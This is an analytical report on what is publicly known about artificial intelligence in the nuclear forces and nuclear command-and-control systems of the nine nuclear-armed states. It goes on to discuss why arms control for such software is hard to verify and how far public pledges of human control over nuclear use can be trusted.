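The Air Force's search for an AI agent to help with the Minuteman III missile shows how modest a "nuclear AI" project can be. The missile entered service in 1970, and its records are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the service wants a single interface to bring together design drawings, maintenance records and other files in near real time. Earlier attempts to centralise the data failed. The project would begin with unclassified but controlled information and might later extend to secret material. The Air Force describes no role for the agent in launching or operating the missiles.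 The agent will count as support use if a contractor builds it, but a tender alone does not reach any level of the ladder.

A Pentagon tender the following month came closer to missile warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, wanted software to fuse data from many sensors into a constantly updated picture. The unit said that existing tools struggled to tell closely spaced objects apart and to track new threats. This suggests that the Pentagon had no fully satisfactory software for the task in September 2026, unless it had some that was too secret for the unit to mention. The stated purpose is space and missile defence, but separating objects in sensor data is also part of judging an attack.

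AI has also been applied to some aircraft with a nuclear role. Saalman describes a support use, in which drones inspect the surface of B-52 bombers, and a 2023 plan to fit the bombers with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. In tests of a drone for air combat, Air Force researchers have let AI agents fly the experimental Valkyrie in formation with an F-15E fighter. The tests' only nuclear link is that the F-15E can carry nuclear bombs.

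### Russia

In his annual interview in December 2025, reported by TASS, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, Sergey Karakayev, said that the forces had more than doubled their drone fleet in a year. He said they would also receive multipurpose models for support, reconnaissance and strike missions. This is the best recent official statement that directly addresses equipment in nuclear units, but it does not establish that they use AI, because soldiers may be steering the drones by remote control.

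Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, raises a similar problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists it among the weapons Russia has been testing, alongside the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile. Kristensen and Korda cite Russian claims that the Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025. An uncrewed weapon has to navigate itself over such distances, but it can do so with inertial navigation and a stored route, without machine learning. Poseidon therefore counts as a weapon in testing, but it is unknown whether it contains any software that learnt from data.

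Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022 and has made the technology a priority in its arms programme for 2027 to 2033. These plans cover the armed forces as a whole. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes a 2015 research proposal specific to the missile forces, which would automate logistics for units with mobile intercontinental missiles. Its designers estimated that the system would improve control and make communications more stable, but the council gives no indication that the forces adopted it.

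Public evidence about AI in Russian missile warning is weaker still, and even the state of the hardware is hard to judge. In December 2025 the independent analyst Podvig wrote in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one of the country's early-warning satellites seemed to be working. He suggested in a later post that the others "may not be dead yet".

### China

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that the country is building capabilities in strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. It discusses military AI separately and calls for human control of "relevant weapon systems" in general. China has not said publicly whether the strategic capabilities it is building use AI.

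Official American assessments describe the equipment in more detail. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. A 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, describes over-the-horizon radars and warning satellites whose data would go to joint command posts. Saalman infers that AI would help the missile forces sift this data. It probably would, but these assessments establish only that AI could be useful in China's warning system, as it could in any other.

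More specific information is available about Chinese research. In 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile manufacturer, began work on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. Both projects are directly relevant to missile warning, but they should be classed as research until there is evidence that an operational radar uses the results. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, has also published work on generative AI and on neural networks for analysing images of particles. This work resembles that of the American laboratories, but China has given much less official explanation of it.

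China's clearest progress is in strategic AI, outside NC3. In April 2022 it equipped the commercial Jilin-1 satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Precision, in the technical sense, is the share of reported detections that are correct, so the figure does not measure how many objects the satellite missed. Saalman also describes a satellite that tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022, and another, thought to carry AI processors, that photographed the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. The article she cites for both events dates from April 2022, before either happened, so at least the reference must be wrong. A carrier or a naval base is also much easier to find than a submerged submarine or a missile launcher under trees.

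The Chinese military also uses language models. Saalman cites press reports that it uses DeepSeek's models for non-combat support and that one laboratory connected an experimental military AI to commercial chatbots. Neither report concerns nuclear forces.

### The other six states

In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. That promise allows AI at almost any level of the ladder. Britain had already stopped publishing its numbers of warheads and deployed missiles in 2021. AI could enter British nuclear forces through the F-35A. The government plans to buy 12 of these American fighters for a NATO nuclear role from the early 2030s, and the American office that manages the F-35 has chosen an AI product to predict maintenance needs. If that product covers the British aircraft, Britain will have AI supporting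 a nuclear mission.

The best clue about AI in France's nuclear forces is the Rafale, the aircraft that carries the country's air-launched nuclear missile. The French company Thales has developed an AI accelerator for the aircraft that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Faster image analysis helps on many conventional missions, and there is no public evidence that France uses it in nuclear ones.

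India also flies the Rafale. Saalman says that the 36 or so aircraft it received by 2022 have the accelerator, but one of the reports she cites, on the upgrade of the reconnaissance pod, dates from November 2024, so India's jets may lack the accelerator unless they have been retrofitted. Better evidence, though of a support use in manufacturing, comes from the director of an Indian missile laboratory, who said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's defence production department published a long list of military AI applications in 2022 that does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman recalls that Indian envoys refused to discuss the subject with her.

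Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Pakistan has warned at the United Nations that AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and accidents, but the warning gives no information about Pakistan's own systems. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no official nuclear AI to describe. In Gaza, it used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel, which generated targets faster than analysts could independently check them. This is evidence of skill and of a willingness to rely on AI in war, but not of a nuclear application. Nazir and Imtiaz describe North Korea's decision-making as almost entirely unknown to outsiders, and there is no firm public evidence about AI in its nuclear forces.

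### How open-source evidence misleads

Officials tend to overstate their use of AI in speeches. A commander who testifies to Congress is usually also asking for money or staff, as Cotton was when he mentioned data scientists. Officials can also understate AI's role, because they have an interest in assuring the public that humans remain in charge. The verbs are often the most useful part of a speech, because "we use" describes a current capability and "we will use" describes one that may be years away. A summary can easily lose that difference.

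Tenders and contracts are more concrete, but they may never produce a working system. The Minuteman III project, for example, follows several failed attempts at the same task. A contract shows what a unit ordered, but usually not whether the order arrived or worked. Much of the evidence on Chinese purchases comes from 2020 contracts, many of them placed by the Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in 2024.

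Budgets are also a poor guide to progress. The Sentinel missile, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, will cost about 81 per cent more than planned and is at least four years late. An analyst judging progress by spending would have thought it was well ahead. NC3 budgets are even harder to interpret, because one modernisation programme can pay for new radios, cables and software together.

Technical papers show what interests researchers, which may not be what their own military is building. Yuan (2026) cites Chinese military articles on AI and future warfare, including one from this year on generative AI. Saalman points out that Chinese academic papers draw heavily on Western writing and often discuss American systems. An American analyst reading such a paper may therefore mistake ideas drawn from an American programme for evidence of a Chinese one.

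Writers use the label "AI" inconsistently. Saalman notes that Minuteman III, despite its sophisticated guidance, does not learn or adapt as an AI system would, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy* describes some automated Soviet weapons as "proto-AI". The Soviet early-warning system Oko was partly automated in 1983, when it mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Perimeter, another Soviet system of the 1980s, could pass on launch orders if the leadership had been killed. Neither system needed machine learning. A government could describe a modern replacement for either one as AI or as routine automation, depending on its audience.

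Analysts also fill gaps by analogy. Saalman infers that AI tools on the B-52 are "likely" on the B-2 as well, because the two bombers need similar capabilities. She writes in the body of her study that China's H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", but in the summary she writes that China "has integrated" AI into both. Kristensen and Korda describe China's new strategic bomber as still in development. Someone who read only the summary would think AI was already in use on an aircraft that has not entered service.

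Writers often state a claim more firmly than the source they cite. Saalman, relying on a 2023 Indian think-tank paper, writes that the Indian Navy "is thought to be" adding AI to the control system of its next warships, including nuclear vessels. Nazir and Imtiaz cite her study as documenting the integration of AI on "nuclear-capable warships", which omits the doubt and may also confuse nuclear propulsion with nuclear weapons. They also attribute to China the use of AI in warship management and in evaluating threat patterns, although Saalman reports both for India. Their claim that all nine nuclear states are building and deploying AI systems that shorten the time for decisions is hard to reconcile with their own remark about how little anyone knows of North Korea.

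A final bias is that some states disclose more than others. The United States looks furthest ahead partly because it publishes tenders and holds hearings, so ranking states by public evidence partly ranks them by openness. Researchers can still estimate hardware in secretive countries. For instance, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Kristensen and Korda base such estimates on visible forces and on how much plutonium and enriched uranium a state has probably produced. Software leaves no comparable trace. Kristensen and Korda also find that nuclear states are generally becoming less transparent.

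| State | What officials have stated | What outsiders infer | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Weapons laboratories use AI; Strategic Command plans it for decision support; the Air Force wants it for Minuteman III records | Support use is well established; the Pentagon wants better tools for sorting sensor data | Whether AI already contributes to nuclear warning or to advice for the President |
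| Russia | Missile forces are receiving many more drones | Some research on logistics; Poseidon must navigate without a crew | Whether the drones, Poseidon or the warning network use machine learning |
| China | It is building early warning and rapid response; it discusses military AI separately | Research on radar data and hypersonic gliders; AI on imaging satellites | Whether any of the research has reached operational warning or command |
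| United Kingdom | Humans will control decisions on nuclear use | AI for maintenance may arrive with the F-35A | Any use on its missile submarines or in their communications |
| France | Humans will control decisions on nuclear use | AI can process images on the Rafale | Any use in nuclear missions, planning or command |
| India | A missile laboratory uses AI in production | Possible use on warships and Rafale jets | Any use in nuclear command or warning |
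| Pakistan | AI in nuclear weapon systems is risky | Very little | Whether it applies its own warning at home |
| Israel | Nothing, since it does not confirm having nuclear weapons | Experience with AI targeting in Gaza might carry over | Any nuclear use at all |
| North Korea | No known statement about AI in its nuclear forces | Almost nothing | Nearly everything, including how it would decide on nuclear use |

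## How unclear development status hinders arms control

Outsiders know that Chinese engineers have studied deep learning for radar data, but not whether any operational radar uses it. Similar gaps exist for every nuclear-armed state. An arms control agreement has to limit something that both sides can identify, and each side has to be able to judge whether the other is complying. Unclear development status makes both harder and gives governments a reason to put off negotiating.

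### No agreed object and no baseline

SALT I limited missile launchers, which each side could count from space. Negotiators who wanted to limit AI in early warning would first have to choose what to count. Copies of a trained model are easy to make and hide. Counting the computer systems that contain AI would give the same weight to one that schedules repairs as to one that alerts a general to incoming missiles. A rival cares most about what a system does, but that depends on how operators have connected and configured the software, which satellites cannot see.

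Limits also need a baseline, an agreed statement of what each side has when the agreement starts. Without one, neither side can tell a later build-up from capabilities that already existed. The Pentagon might need to survey the software in every part of NC3 before it could declare an accurate baseline.

Even an accurate baseline could be out of date within a day. Suppose a data-fusion program shows its results only to analysts who study past missile tests. An engineer then changes a setting, and the same results also appear on a screen in the warning centre. The program has moved from support use to warning, though the building, the computers and perhaps the code are the same. Removal is just as hard to prove. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could confirm that the other side had destroyed its weapons, but an inspector who watched a technician delete a program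 would not know whether other copies existed.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification and calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". But *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. For example, a ban on deep neural networks in missile warning would be fairly clear today, but it would miss whatever method replaces them. A broader ban on "AI" might cover the replacement, but it might also cover rule-based programs that have been in service for years.

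One way around the problem is to limit a visible proxy for the software. For the most advanced commercial AI, the usual candidate is the computing power used to train a model, because large training runs need chips and electricity on an industrial scale. Daley considers this a reasonable choice for now but warns that it will not last, since better algorithms may let a developer reach the forbidden capability with a permitted amount of computing. A limit on computing power also suits nuclear AI poorly. A program that sorts infrared satellite data probably needs far less computing than a leading language model, so it would fall below a threshold set for the largest training runs.

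Peczeli (2024) argues that arms control for emerging technologies should limit the most destabilising applications and leave development unrestricted. This removes the need to count systems, but a rival would still have to find out which application a given system serves.

### What silence proves

A government that suspects its rival of having fielded an AI warning system will look for evidence. If it finds none, how far it should relax depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate as

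p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the estimate before the search and d is the chance of finding the system if it exists.

Suppose analysts estimate a 30 per cent chance that a rival has the system, and would have a 40 per cent chance of detecting it if it existed. In 100 such cases, the rival would have the system in 30, and the analysts would find it in 12 of those and miss it in 18. They would also find nothing in the 70 cases where the rival does not have it. The rival would therefore have the system in 18 of the 88 cases where analysts find nothing, so finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 20 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the analysts would miss just 3 of the 30, and finding nothing would lower the estimate to 3 in 73, or about 4 per cent.

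That difference could change policy. If being caught unprepared is ten times as bad as taking precautions against the system, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. The government would take them after the weak search but not after the strong one. The precautions might include dispersing missiles or planning to launch on warning, which would alarm the rival.

More searching may not help much. If five independent searches each had a 40 per cent chance of finding a program and all failed, the estimated probability that it exists would fall to about 3 per cent. But searches for software are unlikely to be independent, because satellites that missed a program in a bunker last year will be no better able to detect it this year.

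Official denials are also weak evidence. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a state has a particular system at 30 per cent. If the state would always deny having the system when it does not, and would deny it four times in five when it does, a denial lowers the rival's estimate only to about 26 per cent. If the state never comments either way, its silence gives the rival no reason to change the estimate.

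Published research raises suspicion but is weak evidence that a state has fielded a system. Suppose that 90 per cent of states with a fielded system would have published papers on the subject, as would 70 per cent of states without one. If an analyst initially put the probability that a state has a system at 30 per cent, finding such a paper would raise it only to about 36 per cent.

These figures are illustrative. Analysts can only guess at the chance of detecting a real classified programme, and if they cannot say whether it is nearer 40 or 90 per cent, they do not know how much finding no evidence of one should reassure them.

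Each government makes a political judgement about how low the estimate must fall before it will sign an agreement. Daley cites the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, in which Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two governments, not seismologists, chose these figures according to how much doubt they would accept. They had other disputes too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of an agreement on nuclear AI could always describe some program that inspectors would miss. Panda advises against worst-case thinking, since a government that plans for the worst will treat an estimate of 4 per cent much like one of 20 per cent.

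### Dual use and the "dead zone"

Inspections could settle a system's status if states could safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to explain when states can do so.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical form, whether military and civilian versions are developed along the same path, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. When the two look alike, a rival must monitor more closely to detect cheating.

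The second, integration, is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who examine a widespread technology may also learn trade secrets and details of other weapons that use it or are kept near it, a risk that is small for niche technologies.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in modern times. Some of these changed character over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

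| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; early satellites | Agreements with few problems of detection or disclosure |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, widespread | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
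| Hard to distinguish, widespread (the "dead zone") | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the one exception in the dead zone, and it has serious verification problems.

In 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet space facilities but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could do so easily, because Soviet missiles had gone into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States then stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Coe and Vaynman credit the change to satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the United States already had reconnaissance satellites when the 1964 talks failed, and that the missiles and space rockets themselves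 had changed. Both probably mattered, since silos are easy to count only if someone can see them. But the second explanation is more hopeful for nuclear AI, because it means that a government can make its own forces easier for others to identify by how it deploys them. For instance, it could run nuclear warning software on equipment that does nothing else.

The purpose of satellites became harder to determine, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1978, during talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to devise a way for Moscow to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes could attack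 satellites. It also said that the disclosures needed for inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the evidence of what a system is for lies in its code, and showing that code could expose the many other systems that will depend on AI. Their 29 episodes do not directly test this forecast for NC3. They left out technologies that are only components of weapons, that merely improve a weapon's performance, or that serve support functions such as communications, and AI in NC3 could fit any of these descriptions. They say that most of the omitted technologies would have been dead-zone cases without any agreement, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. States could gain a great deal from restraint in nuclear warning, so the absence of treaties on microprocessors or fuel pumps is poor evidence about whether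 they would agree to it.

A narrow use of AI in nuclear forces might fall outside the dead zone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) consider a ban on all military AI probably infeasible but think arms control may be possible in specific cases. Nuclear weapons have few missions, and states usually keep them apart from other forces. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this separation helps explain why states let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants under the NPT. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce Moscow's reasons to attack.

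But the comparison does not hold for the inspection itself, because integration measures how many other secrets an inspector might pick up, not how damaging each would be. Inspectors in West Germany would have learnt about its capacity to build a bomb, whereas an inspector in a missile-warning centre might learn how to blind it. Because NC3 is entangled with conventional missions, only a few of its functions, such as authenticating a launch order, are niche in Vaynman and Volpe's sense. On their scheme, AI in those functions would be niche but hard to distinguish. States have usually dealt with that combination through intrusive inspections, which nuclear commanders would refuse. A narrow agreement therefore has some chance, but probably only if it does not require access to the system.

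Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. States would watch the effects of each other's actions rather than try to find out who owns what. Vaynman and Volpe admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a drone strays over a border, but much less so when a warning system misclassifies a satellite launch as an attack.

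Their theory also deliberately sets politics aside. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2019 that disputes over new weapons are more political than technological, and that states committed to arms control have usually handled them through technical working groups. Vaynman's more recent work gives politics a larger role. CISAC's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of her new book, explains that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control more likely. States that used to rely on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, and states that expect deception may risk an intensively verified one. This political uncertainty differs from the problem with nuclear AI, which is uncertainty about a rival's equipment, but the two could well occur together.

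### Why states wait

It should be easier to give up a technology before armed forces depend on it. Yet arms control has mostly dealt with weapons that at least one side already has. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, revised in 2026, traces this to secrecy:

1. A state with an early lead hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it.
2. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead and by how much.
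3. By the time the leader discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

Canfil concludes that leaders become trapped in competitions they cannot win. A simple calculation, much cruder than his formal model, shows how. Suppose that over thirty years the leader gains 1 unit for each year it stays ahead and loses 1 unit for each year after the rival catches up, while a ban at the outset would give it 0. A leader that expects to stay ahead for twenty years expects to gain 10 units (20 − 10) by refusing the ban. If the rival is really only five years behind, the leader instead loses 20 units (5 − 25).

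Early restrictions appeal mainly to unusually far-sighted governments that suspect their lead will be short. Canfil (2024) writes that the United States abandoned weapons that would have altered the weather because it feared that others might obtain them, not because they were impossible, as people often assume. *Controlling Tomorrow*, a Belfer Center summary of an earlier version of his theory, puts more weight on politics inside a government. While little is known about a technology, officials depend on rival groups of advisers, some wanting to speed up research and others to slow it down. Leaders who are pessimistic about the future may choose an early ban as a hedge. Waiting brings better information but also gives an adversary time to discover the technology's benefits and lose interest in talks.

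According to the Belfer Center summary, early bans are also more common than even supporters of arms control have suggested, and states have agreed to some without the usual conditions of trust or verifiability. The New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* gives the example of the 1899 Hague conference, which adopted declarations against dropping explosives from balloons and against projectiles that spread poison gas. Armies still used gas on a large scale in the First World War, so an early ban may not survive once the weapon looks useful.

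Some features of nuclear AI favour early limits. Much of the underlying research is commercial and spreads quickly, so a leading state has good reason to doubt its lead will last. But few officials can know which state leads in missile warning or decision support. Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible during early adoption as one obstacle to agreement, citing Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026) on why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Governments do not seem to be in a hurry to agree limits. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* called an American–Chinese agreement on AI "extremely unlikely today", but said Washington could take steps to make one more likely later.

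### When more information raises the risk

So far, uncertainty has looked like the problem and information like the cure. That is not always right. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyse a race between two states for a powerful but dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. The race works as follows:

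1. Each state has a fixed research capability, x. Chance determines it, and all values between 0 and some maximum are equally likely.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so extra safety slows it down.
3. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. A parameter called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and when m is extremely large the better performer always wins.
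4. The winner puts the technology into use. This succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, the state would find its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, is easy to work through. Suppose that both states know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The laggard is willing to cut its own safety until winning would be worth no more than letting the leader win, which happens when its safety has fallen to (1 − η) times the leader's. The leader has to cut its own safety just enough to stay in front. Putting these together gives

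leader's safety = Δ ÷ η, up to a maximum of 1.

If capabilities are secret, the leader cannot respond to the gap, because it does not know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' general result then gives a safety level of x ÷ (1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1. For a leader with x = 1.3 and η = 0.9, the two formulas lead to very different risks:

| Rival's capability | Gap | Risk of disaster if capabilities are secret | Risk of disaster if both states know them |
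| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.21 | 0.09 | 32% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 32% | 0% |

Disclosure removes the danger when the rival is far behind, because the leader can take precautions and still stay ahead. When the rival is close, disclosure leads each side to cut safety precautions to get ahead of the other. With these numbers, disclosure reduces the risk only if the gap between them is more than about 0.62.

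Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy also depends on decisiveness, m, which is how strongly a lead in performance affects a state's chance of winning. In a simulation averaged over all possible pairs of states, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy when m was above 6, and safer when it was below 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. They also found that the states would be at least as safe if neither knew even its own capability, since neither could then tell whether cutting corners would benefit it.

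Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. They argue that secrecy made the missile race of the late 1950s more dangerous, because the US Air Force believed Khrushchev's boasts and pressed ahead to catch up. By 1961, however, the United States knew it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Most of the build-up therefore came after the Americans learnt the truth. Sputnik is a better example, because the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its satellite in October 1957 and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme.

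The model's assumptions also limit its use for nuclear AI. It assumes a race with a finishing line, whereas governments add AI to warning systems gradually, and a slightly better program for sorting sensor data would hardly give a state a decisive advantage. Decisiveness is therefore probably low for most AI in NC3, which favours openness. Strategic AI could be different. If the first state to track its rival's submarines reliably would gain a large advantage, learning that the two were close might lead both to field poorly tested systems.

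In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. In NC3, either side's false alarm could start a war, so it more closely resembles an extension of the model where the loser's safety also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk of disaster is higher in that extension, whether capabilities are secret or public, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

The model also does not let states choose what to reveal. Rivals may read a voluntary disclosure as a threat. *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* (O'Meara, 2026) discusses a recent case in which Washington's acknowledgement that it has weapons in space led to fears of a new arms race with China and Russia. The acknowledgement reduced outsiders' uncertainty but did not ease their fears.

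Emery-Xu and colleagues studied the disclosure of capability, not safety, which also matters for confidence-building. A government could describe how carefully it tests a warning system without revealing how well the system performs, and nothing in their results suggests that this would start a race to the bottom.

### How fast militaries adopt AI

Perry World House sees a real but overstated risk that AI, if it changes every few months, could make an agreement obsolete before it takes effect. It argues that the speed of AI research matters less than the speed at which armed forces can work the results into training, doctrine and daily routines. Because that process is slow, an agreement reached now could remain relevant for years. It adds that commercial development gives negotiators one advantage, because some of the technology's standards and testing practices are already public and an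 agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

Nuclear forces are probably slower than most to adopt new technology. *Is AI "Worth the Squeeze" for NC3?* (Fishberg, 2025) contrasts an industry that likes to "move fast and break things" with a nuclear enterprise that has to worry far more about trust. The Air Force's failed attempts to centralise its Minuteman III records also suggest slow adoption.

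Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. This claim and the slow-adoption argument may both be true, since a company can release a model long before a nuclear command would trust it. The slow-adoption argument is therefore strongest for NC3 and weaker for strategic AI, where a military can buy or adapt commercial tools for analysing satellite images without changing its nuclear systems. It also applies better to the first introduction of AI than to later changes. Once a warning centre has installed a learning system and its staff rely on it, an update might take days.

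Slow adoption would also give intelligence services more time to detect a new system. Suppose fielding it takes three years, and each year brings a separate 40 per cent chance of detection. A service that initially put the probability of fielding at 30 per cent would lower it to about 8 per cent after finding nothing for three years. Installation may well offer such chances because it involves contractors, training courses and new equipment, but a software update to a system already in place offers hardly any.

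## Public commitments to human control of nuclear weapons

Because outsiders can see little of this software, governments that want to reassure each other about nuclear AI have mostly made promises. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of the idea that people must stay in control. Some of these commitments cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the sensor data and advice a leader would rely on to make it.

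### How an unverifiable promise can work

A pledge states an intention, but a dishonest government can state the same intention as an honest one. Suppose a pledge brings a government goodwill worth 1 unit, and getting caught breaking it would do the government 10 units of harm. A government that plans to break the pledge will still make it unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is more than 1 in 10. For software inside a classified command system, the chance may be well below that. Honest and dishonest governments would then both make the pledge, and a rival would learn almost nothing from it.

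The pledge may still change what happens inside the government that makes it. The officers, officials and contractors who would have to build the forbidden system know what their leaders have promised. Any of them can object, ask for legal advice or go to a legislator without the help of a foreign inspector. Suppose the government would lose 2 units from this resistance and 10 units from exposure abroad, and it sees a 5 per cent chance of exposure. It will then break the pledge only if automation is worth more than 2.5 units (2 + 0.05 × 10). Without a pledge, any gain would be enough reason to automate.

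The United States has written part of its pledge into law. In 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). An official who wanted to automate those actions would now have to explain the plan to lawyers and perhaps to Congress. Foreign governments can read the law and watch the hearings, which gives them some idea of how much resistance a reversal would meet. They have much less evidence of this kind about China or Russia.

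A promise is most credible when the government making it would want to keep it anyway, and few leaders want a machine to make the most important decision of their lives. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* makes the related point that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons, where automation can bring a decisive advantage in battle.

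Promises of human control over the final launch decision are easier to believe than promises about warning and advice, where the temptation to automate for speed is strongest. A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of a war is an exception. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation, and North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. A pledge from such a government deserves more doubt than the same pledge from one whose submarines at sea allow it to wait before responding.

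### The commitments so far

The most detailed wording is among the oldest. In a joint paper for the NPT review conference in July 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October the US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for the same range of actions. The word "informing" extends the promise to what leaders see before they decide. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that the joint paper never mentions AI (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

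In 2023 the United States tried to persuade other governments to accept almost the same sentence by including it in the first draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines. The version published that November does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states had questioned the principle in closed meetings, saying that a focus on human control might inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons.

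Their worry is reasonable, because a rule about who may order a nuclear strike implies that somebody may, and many non-nuclear states reject that. But leaving the sentence out also meant that Washington's main diplomatic initiative on military AI did not address the technology's most dangerous use. Kimball adds that efforts to promote these principles have stalled under the second Trump administration.

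The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul repeats the sentence, including the phrase "human control and involvement". France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States were among the states that endorsed the Blueprint. The REAIM process began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in A Coruña this year, but Kimball says the process lacks American, Russian and Chinese support.

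In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, and neither signed a document. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see the statement as an echo of the three-power paper. However, it omits that paper's reference to informing and executing such decisions.

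The UN General Assembly used broader language in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use. Until then, it demands "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The opening partly addresses the non-nuclear states' worry, because it presents human control as a temporary measure on the way to disarmament.

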